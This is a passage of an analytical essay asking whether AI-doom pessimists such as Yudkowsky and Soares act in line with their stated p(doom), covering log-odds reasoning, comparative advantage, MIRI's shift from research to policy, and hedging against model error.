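The strength of the objection depends on whether log odds are the goal itself or only a measure of progress towards survival. If they are the goal, doubling odds of one in a trillion is worth as much as doubling even odds. The factor s(1 − s) then drops out, and no p(doom), however extreme, could be a reason to stop. Anyone who wanted to carry on would therefore have a motive to treat log odds as the goal.

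It would also lead to strange choices. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and a second has an equal chance of making it 0.1% or 1%. The second plan gives the better overall chance, 0.55%. But someone who maximises average log odds would turn it down, accepting a slightly greater chance that everyone dies, because on that scale the second plan is worth the same as a sure chance of about 0.3%.

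Yudkowsky's account of his own effort suggests that survival is still his real goal. He writes that he fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because the curve relating log odds to that chance was steeper there, and that he burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard". Someone who valued log odds for their own sake would not care how steep the curve was.

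This is also some of the most direct evidence on his sincerity. The formula implies that he should have cut back if he really became more pessimistic, and he says he did cut back. We have only his word for this, and burnout could explain it without any change in his credence. But critics who cite his continued work should also consider that he reports doing less of it.

Another participant in the discussion defended log odds as a short-term guide for people whose final goal is survival, because small gains can build on each other. If the probability of survival starts at 1%, doubling the odds once adds only about one percentage point, but four doublings raise it to about 14% and a fifth to about 24%. An early doubling that adds little alone could therefore matter a great deal if others follow. But a critic in the same thread pointed out that someone who expected the other doublings should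 already put survival well above 1%. The defence therefore works only for someone who thinks the later gains are possible but unlikely.

Even if Yudkowsky chose the measure to keep himself going, this doesn't show that his real p(doom) is lower. Someone who privately put survival at 30% would not need a special measure to make the work feel worthwhile.

### Soares and the outcome fixed to one part in 2^75

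In 2024 David Matolcsi asked Soares why he worked on AI safety, during an online discussion about whether survivors elsewhere in reality might give an AI something in return for sparing humanity. The participants assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which random quantum events split the world into branches. Soares had argued that if humanity fails, the branches in which the same people survive are probably rarer than one in 2^75, or about one in 38 sextillion.

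Matolcsi took this to mean that the outcome was already fixed. If quantum luck could hardly change it, he did not see how Soares could, and he suggested that Soares might do more good by earning money to buy malaria nets.

Soares replied that physics has probably settled the outcome, but nobody yet knows which way. He was still unsure, for instance, how far argument could sway the public and how sensibly governments would respond if it did. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up in a fully deterministic universe just because the answer was already fixed, even without knowing what it was.

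The reply depends on the difference between physical chance and uncertainty. Once a tossed coin has landed under a cup, the result is no longer a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't looked should still give heads a 50% credence. In the same way, the laws of physics might make survival almost certain or almost impossible while a well-informed person remains unsure. A fixed outcome doesn't make work pointless, because the work may be one of the causes that fix it. For example, a student still has reason to study if her exam result is determined in advance by how much she studies.

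Matolcsi accepted the distinction and raised a better objection. Quantum luck affects who falls ill and how much work they get done, so the luckier branches a year from now contain slightly more of Soares's work than the others. If luck as a whole makes almost no difference to survival, then that extra work makes almost none either. On that assumption, he calculated that a full year of Soares's work could lower the risk by at most 2^−62. Counting only people alive today, a reduction of that size would save about two billionths of a life in expectation. Matolcsi thought the work might still be worth doing given the astronomical stakes, but that at 2^−100 Soares should work on malaria instead.

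Another participant argued that a single quantum event decades ago could have prevented Soares's birth, so if his life's work lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, that event changed the odds far more than 2^−75 would allow.

Soares conceded much of this. He agreed that quantum luck over several decades could easily change the outcome, since it changes who is born. He had meant the tiny fraction to apply close to the end, to people who were all but dead. The 2^75 was roughly the point beyond which survivors would be too rare to buy the dead even one star, not an estimate of how doomed humanity is. Of his own work, he said that the worlds whose survival depends on what he does are "the ones that render my choices meaningful".

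This is a sound principle for making decisions, but it leaves open how probable those worlds are, and that is what determines the value of the work. Take three people who all put survival at 1% and who all expect a push of one millionth wherever a push can have an effect:

- One thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity is safe whatever anyone does and a 99% chance that nothing can save it. Her work saves nobody.
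- One sees a 2% chance that humanity is on a knife edge, with even odds of survival, and thinks it is otherwise lost. His work saves 40 people in expectation.
- One thinks that survival has a real physical chance of 1%, whatever else is true. Her work saves 79.

All three would state a p(doom) of 99%, but only the first would have no reason to do research. A critic who knows only that figure cannot tell them apart. Soares's answer places him with or near the second person, but he did not say how much credence he gives to worlds where the outcome depends on his choices.

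### When the difference is negligible or negative

The reply doesn't help someone who thinks their research makes no difference. One reader of the microdooms estimate listed several reasons to expect a small effect: most research has little influence, somebody else might have done the same work later, and its effects may fade quickly. Another reader noted that estimates are uncertain even for global health charities, which can check their results, and was much more sceptical of such estimates for AI safety.

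Average figures can also overstate what a newcomer adds, because doubling a field from 500 to 1,000 researchers probably less than doubles its chance of success. In the microdooms model with diminishing returns, an extra researcher averts 49 microdooms when the field has 350 people but about 5 when it has 3,500.

In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that almost everybody in the field was avoiding the hard problems and producing work that would predictably be useless for superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with him should expect a typical new project to make almost no difference to the outcome, so it wouldn't be worthwhile at any p(doom).

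He defends MIRI's own research on different grounds. He wrote in 2022 that nobody could be sure the problem was too hard before anyone had tried, and that somebody needed to try in case that was all it took. This is a good reason for a first attempt, but it weakens with each failure, and MIRI did later say that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

Extra research can also make things worse. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, so research that prevents this makes the robot safer but also helps bring it to market. This may be a good trade if alignment is fairly easy, or if dangerous systems fail gradually and visibly. It is a bad one if alignment is very hard, companies don't realise this, and systems seem safe until they are powerful enough to kill everyone. In that case, a little extra research hardly improves the chance of success,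 but it makes companies more willing to build the dangerous system. Near-certain pessimists believe we are in roughly this situation.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, develop a similar worry using a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking bones. They argue that safety work has the same effect if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. By a failure they mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people. They present the argument as a puzzle, though they find it hard to refute.

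An optimist can reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Near-certain pessimists can hardly say that, because they already accept something close to the first assumption. Their best answer draws on a footnote where Cappelen and colleagues point out that if the damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Pessimists who expect the first serious failure to kill everyone can say that the climber has already passed that height, so more chalk cannot make the fall worse.

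But a pessimist who thinks a smaller disaster might come first and frighten governments into stopping AI development does have to worry about research that prevents that disaster. The worry applies much less to research that exposes dangers, because a convincing demonstration could serve as a warning without anybody dying.

The chance of harm need not be large to change the comparison with charity. Suppose a research career has a 55% chance of adding one millionth to the log odds and a 45% chance of subtracting the same amount. The expected increase is a tenth of a millionth. Even at s = 50%, where research has its greatest effect, the career saves 200 present-day lives in expectation, compared with 300 for the donations. Someone who thinks the work is as likely to speed up disaster as to prevent it has no reason to do it at any p(doom).

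## The reply from comparative advantage, and the case of MIRI

A pessimist can concede that research is not humanity's best hope and still have good reason to do it. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who left mathematics for AI safety, thinks a treaty would probably do far more than his own work. But a mathematician with no experience of politics may have much more to contribute to research than to a treaty. This reply draws on the economic idea of comparative advantage, a term people often use loosely to mean whatever somebody is good at.

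### What comparative advantage means

A person has a comparative advantage in one kind of work if they give up less of another kind to do it than other people would. They needn't be better at it than anyone else. Suppose a mathematician can produce 10 units of research or 2 units of policy work in a year, while her colleague can produce 1 unit of either. She is better at both, but she gives up 5 units of research for each unit of policy work, while he gives up only 1. He therefore has the comparative advantage in policy work, and she has it in research. If they need a unit of policy work, they lose less research when he does it.

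How the mathematician should spend her year also depends on the value of each kind of work. Suppose a unit of policy work does three times as much for humanity's survival as a unit of research. Her year is then worth 10 in research and 6 in policy, so she should do research even though she correctly believes that policy is the better hope.

Now suppose she decides that each unit of research is worth half what she had thought. Her year of research is worth 5 and her year of policy work is still worth 6, so she should move to policy. Her comparative advantage is still in research, because she still gives up 5 units of research for each unit of policy work, but those 5 units are now worth less than the unit of policy work.

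| What she believes | Value of her year in research | Value of her year in policy |
|---|---|---|
| A policy unit is worth 3 research units | 10 | 6 |
| Research is worth half as much as she thought | 5 | 6 |
| Policy is worth twice as much as she thought | 10 | 12 |
| Both are worth a tenth as much as she thought | 1 | 0.6 |

Only the last row bears on p(doom). Someone who grows gloomier about everything at once may have a reason to give up on AI and pay for malaria nets, but she has no reason to swap research for policy. She should swap only when a unit of policy work is worth more than 5 units of research. An observer can therefore learn about her relative hopes from her choice between the two, but very little about how likely she thinks doom is.

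The reply gets weaker with time, because people can learn. The mathematician might produce 2 units of policy work in her first year and 6 in her fifth. Retraining is pointless if she expects doom in two years, but if she has spent ten years telling people that policy is the better hope, she has had time to get good at policy work.

If the reply is right, we should expect people to leave research as they lose hope in it relative to the alternatives. MIRI is a good test case because two of the most quoted near-certain pessimists have led it, and its staff have published their reasons for each change of plan.

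### MIRI's research from 2017 to 2022

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mostly mathematical work on what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals.

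In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. Its staff wanted a new basis for AI that people could understand from the start, and they hoped to avoid gradient descent. This process of repeated automatic adjustment produces today's models, but leaves even their makers unsure how they work. MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019. Its *2018 Update* (2018) appealed to software engineers to join and explained why researchers would now keep their results private by default.

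By the end of 2019 the staff felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the reason. He wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that researchers moving too slowly to meet it would do better to switch to something else.

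Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others started different experiments. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, partly because it had no settled plan to put to donors. The admission is good evidence that Soares had really lost hope, because a research institute has little to gain from announcing that its main research has failed.

He and Yudkowsky did not turn to policy then. They were just as pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and had nothing better to suggest. In late 2021 Yudkowsky said in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that he didn't "see a way out through hard work alone", though he allowed for the possibility of a miracle. During 2021 and 2022 MIRI's staff looked for new plans, wrote up their views and debated with other researchers. They also supported the older research on a small scale, and the Agent Foundations team stayed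 the same size. MIRI's yearly spending fell by about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Awkwardly, a MIRI employee has said that a large research push in "2020/2021" was "absolutely the right bet" but produced essentially nothing. The employee may be loosely dating the end of the 2017 programme. If it was a separate project, MIRI made another big technical attempt just as its leaders were announcing how little hope they had.

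### The move to policy

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, set out MIRI's reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI had become even less hopeful of a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The public and politicians had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in solving alignment than in a treaty, despite how little technical progress anyone had made.

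In terms of the mathematician's example, research had become less valuable and policy work more valuable, and either change alone might have justified the move. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, now doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, so a shortage of money was not the obvious reason for the split.

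A surprised reader of the newsletter that announced the split asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor research on the problems that still need solving. The benefit of a pause in AI development, the reader argued, is that people can use the extra time. This is a fair objection, because a treaty would give slow research time to finish. Dropping the research makes more sense for someone who doubts that today's researchers could use the time.

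According to a footnote in Bourgon's announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that people should not try to solve alignment with the intelligence they have now. They would rather people first made themselves smarter, perhaps by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and left alignment to those smarter people. The footnote adds that people at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are. Comparative advantage cannot justify alignment research for somebody who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because ten units of nearly worthless work are still nearly worthless. Another reader asked whether working on uploading wouldn't then be better than promoting international agreements, but accepted that agreements might suit MIRI's strengths.

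By the end of 2025 very little of the old work remained. MIRI (2025) described a communications team of roughly seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Spending had recovered to about $7.1 million for the year, and the median projection for 2026 was $8 million. About $2.3 million of the projected 2026 spending was for research, a category that now included most of the governance work.

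The roles MIRI planned to fill in 2026 were also in communications and governance. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that gifts had roughly tripled its reserves, so it could probably have afforded more technical research if its leaders had wanted it. Its output in 2026 included a memo on China's willingness to cooperate over AI and a news channel called AI StopWatch. In September Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book's publication by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and calling for "all hands on deck".

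### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the change of strategy in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought that in the medium to long term "research is our greater comparative advantage", and she wanted more staff for experimental work.

She wanted MIRI to shift to technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards and ways of measuring whether a system meets them. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

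Thiergart could have been right about MIRI's comparative advantage and still wrong about its strategy. The mathematician in the example keeps her comparative advantage in research, yet she should leave once research has lost half its value. But Thiergart also disputed how much policy work was worth, at least in the short run, which directly challenges the decision. It is also unclear whether research was MIRI's comparative advantage. Later in 2024, MIRI argued that few scientists were explaining the danger candidly to policymakers or the public, and that it had a record of spreading such ideas.

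The evidence since then partly supports both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI reports that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, which supports MIRI's view of its own talents. But no government has agreed to halt the development of superintelligence, so Thiergart's doubts about quick regulatory success also look reasonable. MIRI partly followed her advice, too. Harlan Stewart of MIRI announced a new team under her to study the technical side of regulation, initially made up of her and the researcher Peter Barnett. Barnett had just written a report with Jeremy Gillen arguing that catastrophe is the default result of training powerful AI without fundamental advances, a technical argument that campaigners can use.

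One reader of the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken idea about absolute rest. Progress came suddenly once Einstein dropped that idea. If alignment is like that, the failure of MIRI's programme is better evidence that MIRI's assumptions were wrong than that the problem is too hard. The mathematician should then lower her confidence in her own approach a great deal, and her confidence in research in general much less.

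### Did conduct follow belief?

The critics' best evidence is how long the change took. The Financial Times reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards, and he then spent about six years on research. Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone, yet MIRI kept a technical team for another two and a half years.

The second delay is fairly easy to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares had withdrawn their own main efforts from the 2017 programme by December 2020, well before the "death with dignity" post. Other researchers carried on with agent foundations, and Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey found that some of MIRI's researchers were far more hopeful than its leaders. A manager who keeps paying more hopeful colleagues for a while reveals little about his own credence. Besides, having little hope for research is a reason to leave it only if something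 else looks better, and MIRI saw nothing better until 2023.

The years from 2014 to 2020 are harder to explain. Soares's defenders can reply that a treaty looked even less likely then, which agrees with what Bourgon wrote in 2024. But Bourgon was looking back and had a new strategy to justify. A 2014 document in which MIRI's leaders weighed policy work against research and rejected policy work would be much stronger evidence.

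The cynical explanation, that MIRI simply followed the attention, fits the timing of only the second step. MIRI turned to journalists and senators in 2023, when they became interested in AI doom, and it gives the warm reception as one of its reasons. But MIRI's leaders had already cut back their research in 2020, when few people outside the field were listening.

The record fits the reply reasonably well. Each time Yudkowsky and Soares reported less hope in research, they did or supported less of it. But this is evidence about their hopes for research, and someone with a p(doom) of 70% might have done the same. The inference is also hard to apply to them today, because they have not been doing technical work since 2023. Critics who still doubt their stated odds have to argue from the pair's earlier careers or from other evidence.

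### Sunk costs and identity

People also stay in jobs for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. One is sunk costs, meaning time or money they have already spent and cannot get back. Sunk costs should not affect what people do next, but people often carry on with a failing project because they have put so much into it.

MIRI's leaders abandoned the 2017 programme after about three years, when it was their largest research effort. If sunk costs had governed their decisions, they would have kept it going. They let some staff try to rescue it, which could suggest reluctance to write off the investment but could equally have been sensible. Soares still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought that poor execution might explain the failure, in which case a small second attempt was worth making.

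Sunk costs and comparative advantage are easy to confuse, because "I have spent ten years learning this" can express either. The ten years can't be recovered, but the skill is still useful. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a researcher would choose the same work if they woke up with the same skills and no memory of acquiring them. If so, they are following their comparative advantage.

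Identity might do more to keep people in technical work. Someone who has thought of themselves as an alignment researcher since their twenties may find it painful to become anything else. MIRI as an organisation has shown little such attachment. It began by trying to speed up AI, then worked on alignment, then on building a community of people concerned about existential risk, then on two kinds of research, and now campaigns to stop superintelligence. Bourgon wrote that MIRI tries not to make any particular belief or strategy part of its identity.

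A critic commenting under MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk Magazine, which suggested a different attachment. Collier observed that Yudkowsky's early writing concerned hand-coded AI and that today's systems work in a completely different way, yet he and Soares still reach the same conclusions. She called them "persistently unable to update their priors". A MIRI employee answered that the type of AI was never central to the argument, and that a person can be sure a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. The employee added that neural networks make the problem worse, since even their builders don't understand them.

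Whoever is right, Collier's complaint counts against the inference that Yudkowsky and Soares really hold lower odds of doom. She thinks they hold their belief too firmly, whereas the critics in this dispute suspect they hold it less firmly than they say. Explaining the work by sunk costs or identity doesn't support those critics either. A researcher who stays out of habit or pride may be acting irrationally but can still sincerely think doom is nearly certain.

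### Researchers who stayed technical

Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI closed the Agent Foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found a grant. For his own "sanity & happiness", he was mostly taking a break from worrying about that and getting back to research. He was working without a salary, so he evidently cared about the research. But someone who does research partly to stay sane would probably do it whether he thought the odds of doom were high or much lower.

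Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns as the human brain does, has explained his choice in more detail. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes his p(doom) in words, comparing it to the point in a film when the hero has lost all his powers, the villain is stronger than ever and the audience can't imagine how the writers will get out of it. He also calls colleagues who put survival at 50% much more optimistic than he is, so his own p(doom) is above 50%, but nothing he writes there places it at 95%.

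Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms. Far fewer people work on brain-like AI than on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He adds, as his "undiplomatic answer", that he expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI. They have kept improving since, which makes brain-like AGI less likely to come first, but their progress may also draw even more researchers away from brain-like AI.

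Byrnes's account tests the idea that people just do what they are good at. He finds neuroscience much easier and more satisfying than alignment. Working on neuroscience in 2024 felt like zipping down a street, and working on alignment in 2025 felt like wading through waist-deep mud. He switched anyway because he thought most of the value lay in alignment. Like the mathematician who moves to policy, he accepted getting less done in exchange for a higher value per unit of work.

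Byrnes openly says that both of his general plans for alignment have severe problems that may have no solution. His stated aim for 2026 was to make progress towards either solving the alignment problem or proving that it has no solution. Such a proof would be a technical result with obvious political uses, so even someone who thought alignment impossible could have reason to work on one. His next annual review, published in December 2026, starts from the same view of the danger and includes plans for 2027.

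### When AI systems do the research

At the end of 2025 Byrnes used language models to find typos and unexplained jargon in his drafts, but not as a "thought partner" for new research. Many researchers already use them for more than that. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure covers all of that work, not just safety, but alignment researchers use the same tools.

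The effect on the mathematician depends on whether AI systems add to her work or replace it. If they let her direct four times as much research, her year yields 40 units instead of 10. Even at half the original value per unit, that is worth 20, so she should stay in research unless AI helps her policy work just as much. But if the systems would have produced 36 of those 40 units without her, she adds only 4. At half value, her year of research is then worth 2, less than the 6 she would produce in policy.

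Policy work may be harder to hand over to AI, because a legislator weighing a warning about AI will probably want to question a person. Within research, people may remain better than AI at choosing problems and checking answers. Checking matters a great deal to a near-certain pessimist, who has little reason to trust an alignment proposal from a system that might be misaligned. AI could therefore make skill at spotting subtle errors more valuable and skill at producing many routine results less valuable.

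In economic theory, a person keeps a comparative advantage in something even if AI systems become better at everything, as long as those systems are in limited supply. Running a system on a proof means not running it on something else, so a person can still usefully take over the task where the system's relative advantage is smallest. The theory does not guarantee that this task will be worth much, so a researcher could follow her comparative advantage and still make almost no difference to whether humanity survives.

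## The reply that pessimists hedge against their own error

Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone can still admit that they may have misunderstood the problem and choose work that would be useful if so. This is a form of hedging, like an investor buying something that pays if their main bet fails.

### Two kinds of credence

A person's inside view is the credence they reach using their own model of the problem, before allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Their all-things-considered credence also takes into account that possible error and the opinions of others. When people ask the alignment researcher Rohin Shah for his p(doom), he gives his inside view by default, and he says his all-things-considered credence is pretty similar.

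An inside view and a final estimate can also be far apart. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why* describes an earlier estimate that started from 11 claims, most of them reasons for optimism, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. Putting a probability on each gave an inside view of about 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high, adjusted it for biases and for factors the model had left out, and arrived at 3.38%.

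That adjustment divided the odds of doom by about 17. The same division would bring an inside view of 99% down to 85%, but one of 99.9% only down to 98.3%. So someone whose inside view is extreme enough can allow for a lot of error and still be nearly certain. None of the near-certain pessimists seems to have published estimates from both before and after such an adjustment, so outsiders have to guess which one they are hearing.

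*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* uses "all-things-considered" for the odds of doom that don't assume AI development stays on its present course. The term is confusing here because a person can drop that assumption and still make no allowance for being wrong.

### Planning for the case where the grim model is wrong

Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a grim model, on which doom is 99.9% likely, and gives the other 10% to a kinder model, on which it is 50% likely. Then

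P(doom) = 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.949

so her all-things-considered credence is about 95%. Now suppose her work adds the same small amount δ to the log odds of survival on either model. By the s(1 − s) rule, it raises the probability of survival by about

0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 × δ + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × δ ≈ 0.0009δ + 0.025δ

The kinder model accounts for about 96.5% of the total, although she thinks it is probably false. So she can sincerely put doom at 95% and still plan almost entirely for the case where the grim model is wrong. To be worth as much to her, a project that helps only under the grim model would have to shift the log odds about 28 times as far as one that helps only under the kinder model.

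The table shows results for different weights she might give the more optimistic model. The last column counts only people alive today and again assumes that one career adds a millionth to the log odds.

| Weight on the kinder model | Overall p(doom) | Share of the work's value from the kinder model | Lives one career saves in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 96.5% | 207 |
| 5% | 97.4% | 93% | 108 |
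| 1% | 99.4% | 72% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 99.85% | 20% | 10 |
| 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 8 |

Even when her overall p(doom) is 99.4%, most of the value of her work comes from the chance that the kinder model is true, which she puts at 1%. This holds as long as she puts that chance above about 0.4%.

However, hedging is a weaker reason to do research than it first appears. A 10% chance of error raises the expected number of lives her career saves from 8 to 207, which is still fewer than the 300 she could save by donating to malaria charities. She would save 380 if she saw a 5% chance of survival and had no doubts about her model. The hedged figure is lower because it includes a 90% chance that almost nothing she does will matter. Doubt about her model gives her a good reason to prefer some projects to others, but to justify research over malaria nets, she still needs a larger effect on the odds of survival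 or some concern for future generations.

### Whether the reply concedes the critics' point

If this researcher tells a journalist that doom is 99.9% likely, she is reporting only her inside view. The critics are then right that her real credence is lower, since all things considered she puts doom at 95%, but that is still near-certainty, so the point does little for their case. If she gave the more optimistic model a weight of 40%, however, her all-things-considered credence would be about 80%, and "99.9%" would have seriously misled people.

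If she tells the journalist 95%, she has already counted the chance that she is wrong, so the critics can't infer from her hedging that she is secretly more optimistic.

The higher someone's stated probability of doom, the less room it leaves for the possibility that they are wrong. If a more optimistic model gives even odds of survival, the overall chance of survival must be at least half the weight placed on that model. Someone who puts doom at 99.5%, all things considered, can therefore give the optimistic model a weight of at most 1%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% allows at most 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Either his figure leaves out the possibility of error, or he is extraordinarily confident that no such model is true.

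A person can doubt their model much more than this and still sincerely state a very high figure if they expect most errors to make things worse. Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 post that they do. He writes that when someone is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually blows up even earlier than expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. Suppose a pessimist sees a 20% chance that her grim model is seriously mistaken, but thinks only one mistake in ten would help, by raising the chance of survival to 50%. Helpful mistakes then add one percentage point to the chance of survival, so her p(doom) is about 99%. If half of the mistakes would help, it falls to about 95%. Her answer depends on the fraction of helpful mistakes, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

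The best evidence about Yudkowsky's own figure comes from Ngo and Yudkowsky, a transcript of a September 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky had been saying that humanity needed a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that his model did not predict. Ngo had taken the word to mean something with negligible probability, and Yudkowsky corrected him, pointing out that events that improbable "are not much use in plans". When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky said he would probably not publish a number even if he had one. Ngo then asked whether it was more or less than 10%, and Yudkowsky answered "Less."

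This suggests that his pessimism already allows for error, because the question was about the cases where his model fails. It doesn't establish his exact p(doom), since "less than 10%" fits 91% as well as 99.5%. When Ngo worried that Yudkowsky was ignoring his own possible biases, Yudkowsky replied that he was "just adjusting my confidence levels and proceeding". He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should try to work out which way is north but should not walk as confidently as if he had a map.

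Yudkowsky admits that when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he focused on how an AI might improve itself and missed that developers could make rapid progress simply by using far more computing power. Ngo thought a surprise of that size should make Yudkowsky less confident in his other abstract arguments. Yudkowsky answered that it was reasonable to expect another surprise, but not one that brought a particular benefit. His 2008 mistake was also to underestimate how easily AI could become powerful, so correcting it gave him little reason for hope.

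Listeners who apply their own discounts can add to the confusion. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, found the pessimists' arguments persuasive and arrived at a middling probability, then lowered it to about 5% because of worries about the social pressures involved. The employee added that this habit probably gives pessimists an incentive to state more extreme figures. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it. If the pessimists have already allowed for error, such a listener is partly discounting for the same doubts twice.

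### Preparing for a miracle

When somebody asked Yudkowsky in September 2021 what alignment researchers should work on, he first said he didn't know. He then added that people could hope for a miracle that violated some part of his model, and "try to prepare for that unknown miracle".

It may seem impossible to prepare for something unknown, but he had a reason to think it would help. He told Ngo that his low estimate owed less to the rarity of miracles than to how unprepared humanity was to use one. In symbols,

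P(a miracle saves us) = P(miracle) × P(we can use it, given that it happens)

If the chance of a miracle is 20% and the chance of being able to use it is 10%, the chance of rescue is 2%. Raising the chance of being able to use it to 15% raises the chance of rescue to 3%, even though the miracle is no more likely.

Yudkowsky gave examples of such preparation. He wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results, because he thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need such a team. He also wanted the AI company DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries within small groups without harming their careers. He reasoned that even a miraculous advance in alignment would take time to apply, and that there would be no time if rivals could copy the underlying AI research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later suggested that people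 think through the relatively plausible miracles in advance, along with the evidence that would show one was happening.

Yudkowsky also warns against a kind of planning that looks very similar. His 2022 post imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and argues that everyone will die anyway if it can't work, so people should act as if it will. Yudkowsky calls this stepping out of reality. His main practical objection is that people don't stop at one comfortable assumption. If a plan needs four independent things to be true, each with a probability of 30%, the chance that all four hold is less than 1%. He writes that even if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". He adds that desperate schemes often do harm when their assumptions turn out to be false, and draw people away from more realistic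 work.

The imagined reader and the mixture calculation both focus on a case that is probably false, but the reader counts on one particular way the grim model might be wrong in our favour, while the kinder model covers all of them. Suppose there are 50 equally likely ways, which share the 10% between them. A scheme that relies on one of them has a 0.2% chance of being relevant. General preparation that helps a tenth as much in each case, but helps in all 50, is worth five times as much. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently tell people to prepare for a miracle and forbid them to count on their favourite one.

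### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offers a more cheerful way of thinking about long odds, based on a friend's comparison to the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come, even if that is unlikely, because trying to limit the damage usually just means losing more slowly.

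Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mood differs. He tells people not to assume that some unlikely scheme will work, and says that playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for one. He distinguishes comfortable assumptions from conditions that humanity needs to survive. If every successful plan needs both an alignment method and a slower race between companies, a researcher can reasonably work on the method while doubting that the race will slow. If the race doesn't slow, her work is wasted, but no other plan would have succeeded either.

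Several readers of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* doubted that the idea was useful. One objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a card player knows the deck, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Another noted that one out might be that the next few turns "will not be as devastating as I think they will". A player who hopes for that should make generally sound moves and avoid desperate ones. This objection seriously weakens the metaphor as a description of a hedge, because the pessimist's most important out is that her own forecast is too gloomy.

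A third reader thought the advice would not scale, because a hundred people without shared leadership would each pick a different out and often get in one another's way. The reader also said the phrase gave "the illusion of having a strategy" without directing attention anywhere useful. Others worried that somebody might conclude that only a dangerous plan was left, and one noted that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem.

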